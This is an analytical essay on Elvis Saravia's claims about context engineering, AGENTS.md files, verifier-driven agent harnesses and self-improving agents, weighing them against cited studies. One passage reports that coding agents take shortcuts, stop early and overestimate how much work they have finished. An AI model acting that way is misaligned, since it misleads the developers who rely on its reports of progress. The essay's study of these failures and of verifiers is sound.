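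Time horizons don't measure cost, latency or overthinking. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but a developer choosing a setting needs to know how much slower a model is with thinking on than with it off. Overthinking was still a problem in July 2026. A researcher told Quanta Magazine that month, in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), that reasoning models were more accurate but that a lot of the text in their chains of thought wasn't useful and could be removed. Developers still pay for that text, so it still makes sense to try routine requests with thinking off first.

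## Prompting, agents and his judgments about hype

Users no longer have to ask a reasoning model for a chain of thought, but Saravia wrote in his context engineering guide that prompt engineering matters more than ever. He said that people who predicted it would soon be dead "were very wrong." He called its new name, context engineering, "another fancy term" for important work, though he liked how broad the term was and thought that people should perhaps have used it from the start.

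Saravia wrote that top AI researchers had made this prediction, but he didn't name any or explain what they meant by prompt engineering. Their meaning matters because his own definition of context engineering is very broad. It includes designing everything the model receives, filtering out irrelevant information and measuring whether changes help. Those skills would all become unnecessary only if models needed almost nothing from developers. Researchers who meant only that clever phrasing would stop being useful could have been right without contradicting him.

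### What each piece of context does

The guide's main example shows the planner in Saravia's research assistant working on the question about developer news from OpenAI. He built it in n8n, a tool for linking apps and AI models into automated workflows.

| Context | What the planner receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A role as a research planner, and the task of splitting a question into searches | Makes the model plan searches instead of answering the question |
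| Marked-off question | The user's question between a pair of tags | Separates the question from the instructions |
| List of fields | A query, source type, time period, subject area and priority for each search | Specifies where to look, how far back and what matters most |
| Current date | The date and time, which n8n fills in at each run | Lets the model turn "recent" into actual dates |
| Sample output | Two finished searches in JSON, a format that programs can read | Gives the next step in the workflow a predictable structure |

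In the run Saravia printed, the planner produced one search for news about OpenAI's announcements and another for its official blog and press releases. Both covered the week from 24 June to 1 July 2025. His instructions didn't specify how many days "recent" meant. The sample output used a period of eight days, and because a sample can easily set a rule the developer didn't intend, the model may have followed it. It may also have chosen a week on its own.

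Saravia also built a version that stores the planner's searches and reuses them when someone asks a similar question, which saves time and money. He doesn't mention that a stored search for the latest news could include the dates of the week when the model planned it. Unless the system recalculates those dates, a user who asks the same question a month later will get old news.

Saravia gives a sensible reason for each piece of context in the example, but doesn't show how much any piece helps. He asks how developers can know their context engineering works if they don't measure it, yet he doesn't compare his full prompt with the one-line instruction he thinks many developers would settle for.

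### Does prompting still matter?

Saravia's claim could mean that the exact wording of a prompt still matters, or that someone still has to decide what information the model gets. The evidence for each reading is different.

The instruction-following study by Li and colleagues provides some evidence about the effect of wording. They found that a short request to reason step by step could make one model perform much worse and barely affect another. But the request also changes what a model does before it answers, so the study provides little evidence about smaller changes in phrasing.

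In *Prompt Engineering for Beginners*, Saravia (2026) made larger claims for technique. He wrote that giving the model a role "shifts its whole register" and that XML-style tags make long prompts "dramatically more reliable", but he offered no measurements for either claim. Most of his other advice is about supplying missing information. In one example, someone who wants two sentences asks for "a summary" and gets six paragraphs. The fix is to state the length, and almost any wording would probably work.

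Researchers have tested the value of extra information more directly, using context files. These text files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, list the commands a coding agent should run and the conventions it should follow in a repository (a project's code). Saravia (2026) admitted in *Does AGENTS.md Actually Help Coding Agents?* that he had put one in every serious project and assumed it made the agent meaningfully better.

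The article describes *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a study from ETH Zurich by Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on real software issues with no context file, one written by an LLM, or one written by the project's developers. Some tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a standard coding benchmark. The other 138 came from 12 less popular Python repositories whose developers had already written context files, which averaged 641 words.

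Saravia reports that LLM-written files lowered success by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, and raised costs by more than 20%. Developer-written files raised success by 4%. The agents did follow the files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of how the code was organised didn't help them find the right place to work sooner. When the researchers removed the rest of a project's documentation, LLM-written files improved results by 2.7%, which suggests that the files mostly repeated what the agent could already read.

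Saravia concluded that developers should keep these files short and include only what an agent can't learn from the repository. The results support this advice, but he was too confident about the benefits when he called the 4% "a meaningful gain". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, developer-written files did significantly better than LLM-written ones, but neither kind differed significantly from having no file. Saravia also wrote that the 4% was an average across both benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with his own explanation that the popular repositories in SWE-bench tend not to have developer-written files.

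His claim that every context file adds 20% to costs is also too general. Osmani's *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* compares the ETH results with another study, in which an AGENTS.md file cut the median running time by 28.64% and the number of output tokens by 16.58%. Osmani attributes the difference to the file's contents.

A later experiment found even less benefit. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) covers 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories. Changing how the agents received context made no measurable difference to whether their code was correct. When the agents failed, it was because they couldn't implement the solution, not because they lacked knowledge of the repository. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

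These studies support only a modest version of the second reading of Saravia's claim. A model needs to be given information it can't get elsewhere, such as an unusual choice of tools. But a coding agent can read the repository itself, so it already does some of the selecting that Saravia assigns to the developer. He partly expected this, and wrote in the guide that people could build methods to automate context engineering, though the tools he had seen needed more work.

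If the writer Drew Breunig is right, the case for context engineering also depends partly on what the best models cost. In August 2026 Willison (2026) quoted him recalling that it used to feel silly to spend much time on context, because a new model would soon cover up most of the problems at the same price or less. Then Anthropic released Fable, which was excellent but so expensive that developers began to think about which model should do which work.

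DAIR.AI earns money from the skills that Saravia recommends. His context engineering guide draws on a paid course about building agents with n8n, and DAIR.AI charged $1,199 for a live course of this kind in late 2025. The beginners' article promotes nine labs as enough to take a reader from a single sentence to "a fully engineered prompt". This commercial interest is a good reason to look for outside evidence, especially since the article most obviously written to sell a course has the least evidence. But Saravia also publicised a study that cast doubt on his own habits, and he advised readers to write less. He would have had little reason to do either if he only wanted to sell prompting courses.

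### What he expects from agents

The Bluesky account linked to Saravia's newsletter called 2025 "a huge year for AI Agents" and described scientific discovery as AI's next big goal. It also asked for the evidence behind a claim about hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Since he may not have written these posts, they are weaker evidence of his views than his signed articles.

In the fullest of those articles on agents, *Autonomous Long-Running Coding Agents* (21 June 2026), Saravia argued that progress in autonomous coding was now coming from "better control systems" more than from better prompting. He wrote it with Codex and Claude Code, so some of the phrasing may be theirs, but the article carries his name and draws on a class he taught.

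The control system he has in mind, often called a harness, is the software that gives a model tools and instructions, keeps it running and checks its work. In Saravia's version, the developer first writes a goal that specifies the result, the proof required, any limits on the agent's actions and, if possible, a budget. For a research experiment, the goal might set a target score on data the agent hasn't used and require the result to beat an existing method.

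The agent then works towards the goal, and a separate evaluator checks the result. Saravia recommends ordinary software tests wherever they are enough to judge the result. For questions such as whether a report is coherent or a web page matches its design, he would add a second agent as a judge. If the work falls short, a loop sends the agent back with new instructions. He also suggests using different models for planning, doing the work and checking it.

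Anthropic has reported good results from a similar design, in which planner, generator and evaluator agents built full applications in sessions lasting several hours. Its engineers had also found that harness design substantially affected long coding tasks, though in earlier versions agents still tended to go off course on complex ones.

Saravia wrote that agents take shortcuts, stop early, overestimate how much they have finished and produce "confident but weak plans", especially when dealing with recent papers or unfamiliar benchmarks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* supports his caution. It tested 15 agents on two benchmarks, checking, for example, whether they behave the same way each time and cope with small changes. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

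His remedy is less certain. He wrote that trusting agents more would not solve these problems, but that better control systems would. Whether they would depends on the verifier, the part of the system that decides whether the work is good enough. Suppose an agent gets a task right on 60% of its attempts, and the loop repeats until the verifier accepts the work. The verifier accepts all correct work and rejects 80% of incorrect work, and each attempt is independent.

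- **Correct work accepted on a given attempt:** 60%.
- **Wrong work accepted:** 40% × 20% = 8%.
- **Share of accepted work that is correct:** 60 / (60 + 8) = 88%.

The loop has raised the success rate from 60% to 88%. Now suppose the task is unfamiliar, so the agent succeeds on only 20% of its attempts and the verifier catches only half the mistakes. The share of accepted work that is correct is then 20 / (20 + 40), or 33%, which is better than 20% but still leaves two thirds of accepted work wrong.

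Saravia sees this danger himself. He wrote, based on his own research, that models struggle significantly to verify things unlike their training data. A verifying agent is therefore likely to be weakest on the same unfamiliar tasks where the working agent makes bad plans. He called verifiers an open area of research and expected companies to invest heavily in them.

The problem is most serious for scientific discovery, where the work is supposed to be new. Loop Daily (2026), a digest of X posts about agents, summarised Natasha Malpani's comparison of two cases. In the first, run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent carried out 700 experiments in 48 hours and found 20 improvements. It had one number to improve, one file to edit and a check that took seconds. In the second, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős without a verifier to guide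 each step. Saravia's claim that autonomy "only works" with a reliable verifier is therefore too strong if he means a verifier that checks the work along the way. Mathematicians can still check a finished proof, but results in many other kinds of research are harder to check.

### Self-improving AI

In June 2026, Saravia's X profile listed self-improving AI as his work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the main goal of self-improving agents as adapting from experience in a controllable way, with little or no human input. It reports that such agents are moving from research prototypes into real use.

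Saravia also emphasised control. Posting on X as elvis (2026) on 19 April, he praised a paper on Autogenesis, a protocol in which agents look for gaps in their own abilities and propose improvements. He thought people needed to think harder about how they design agent systems, and pointed to the protocol's "auditable lineage and rollback", which means the system records where each change came from and can undo it.

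Saravia recommends a much simpler method in his June article. An agent reads the last thirty days of its work sessions, looks for recurring mistakes, and proposes new rules for the project's instruction file. This improves the harness but doesn't change the model, so it is a long way from an AI that designs a more capable successor.

Research offers some support for this method. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Disentangling Agent Self-Evolution*, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote harness improvements about as useful as those from Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could therefore use a cheap model to study past sessions. However, weak models gained little from a better harness when they did the tasks themselves.

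Researchers in Harbin and Singapore reported a less encouraging result in a preprint that Loop Daily also covered. They tested ten LLMs in four agent frameworks and found that agents used full records of past successes well but ignored condensed lessons, even when they had no other guidance. Saravia's rules are also condensed lessons, but they may work better if they are as specific as the instruction to use uv, which agents in the ETH study followed.

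In mid-June, after Fable became temporarily unavailable, Saravia posted that the harness he had spent six months building had turned out to be the best defence against losing the model, according to Loop Daily's paraphrase. He argued that people who lock themselves into one tool or provider can't take advantage of recursively self-improving AI, because they give up control over cost, decisions and context.

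He is right that a developer with a portable harness can switch models more easily. The rest of the argument is weaker, since a provider could build self-improvement into its own tools. Owning the harness also may not be enough. According to the same digest, Hexo Labs built an agent that updates both its harness and its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent scored 70.1% on LawBench, a legal benchmark, compared with 50% for a version that changed only the harness. Developers who rent a closed model usually can't change its weights freely.
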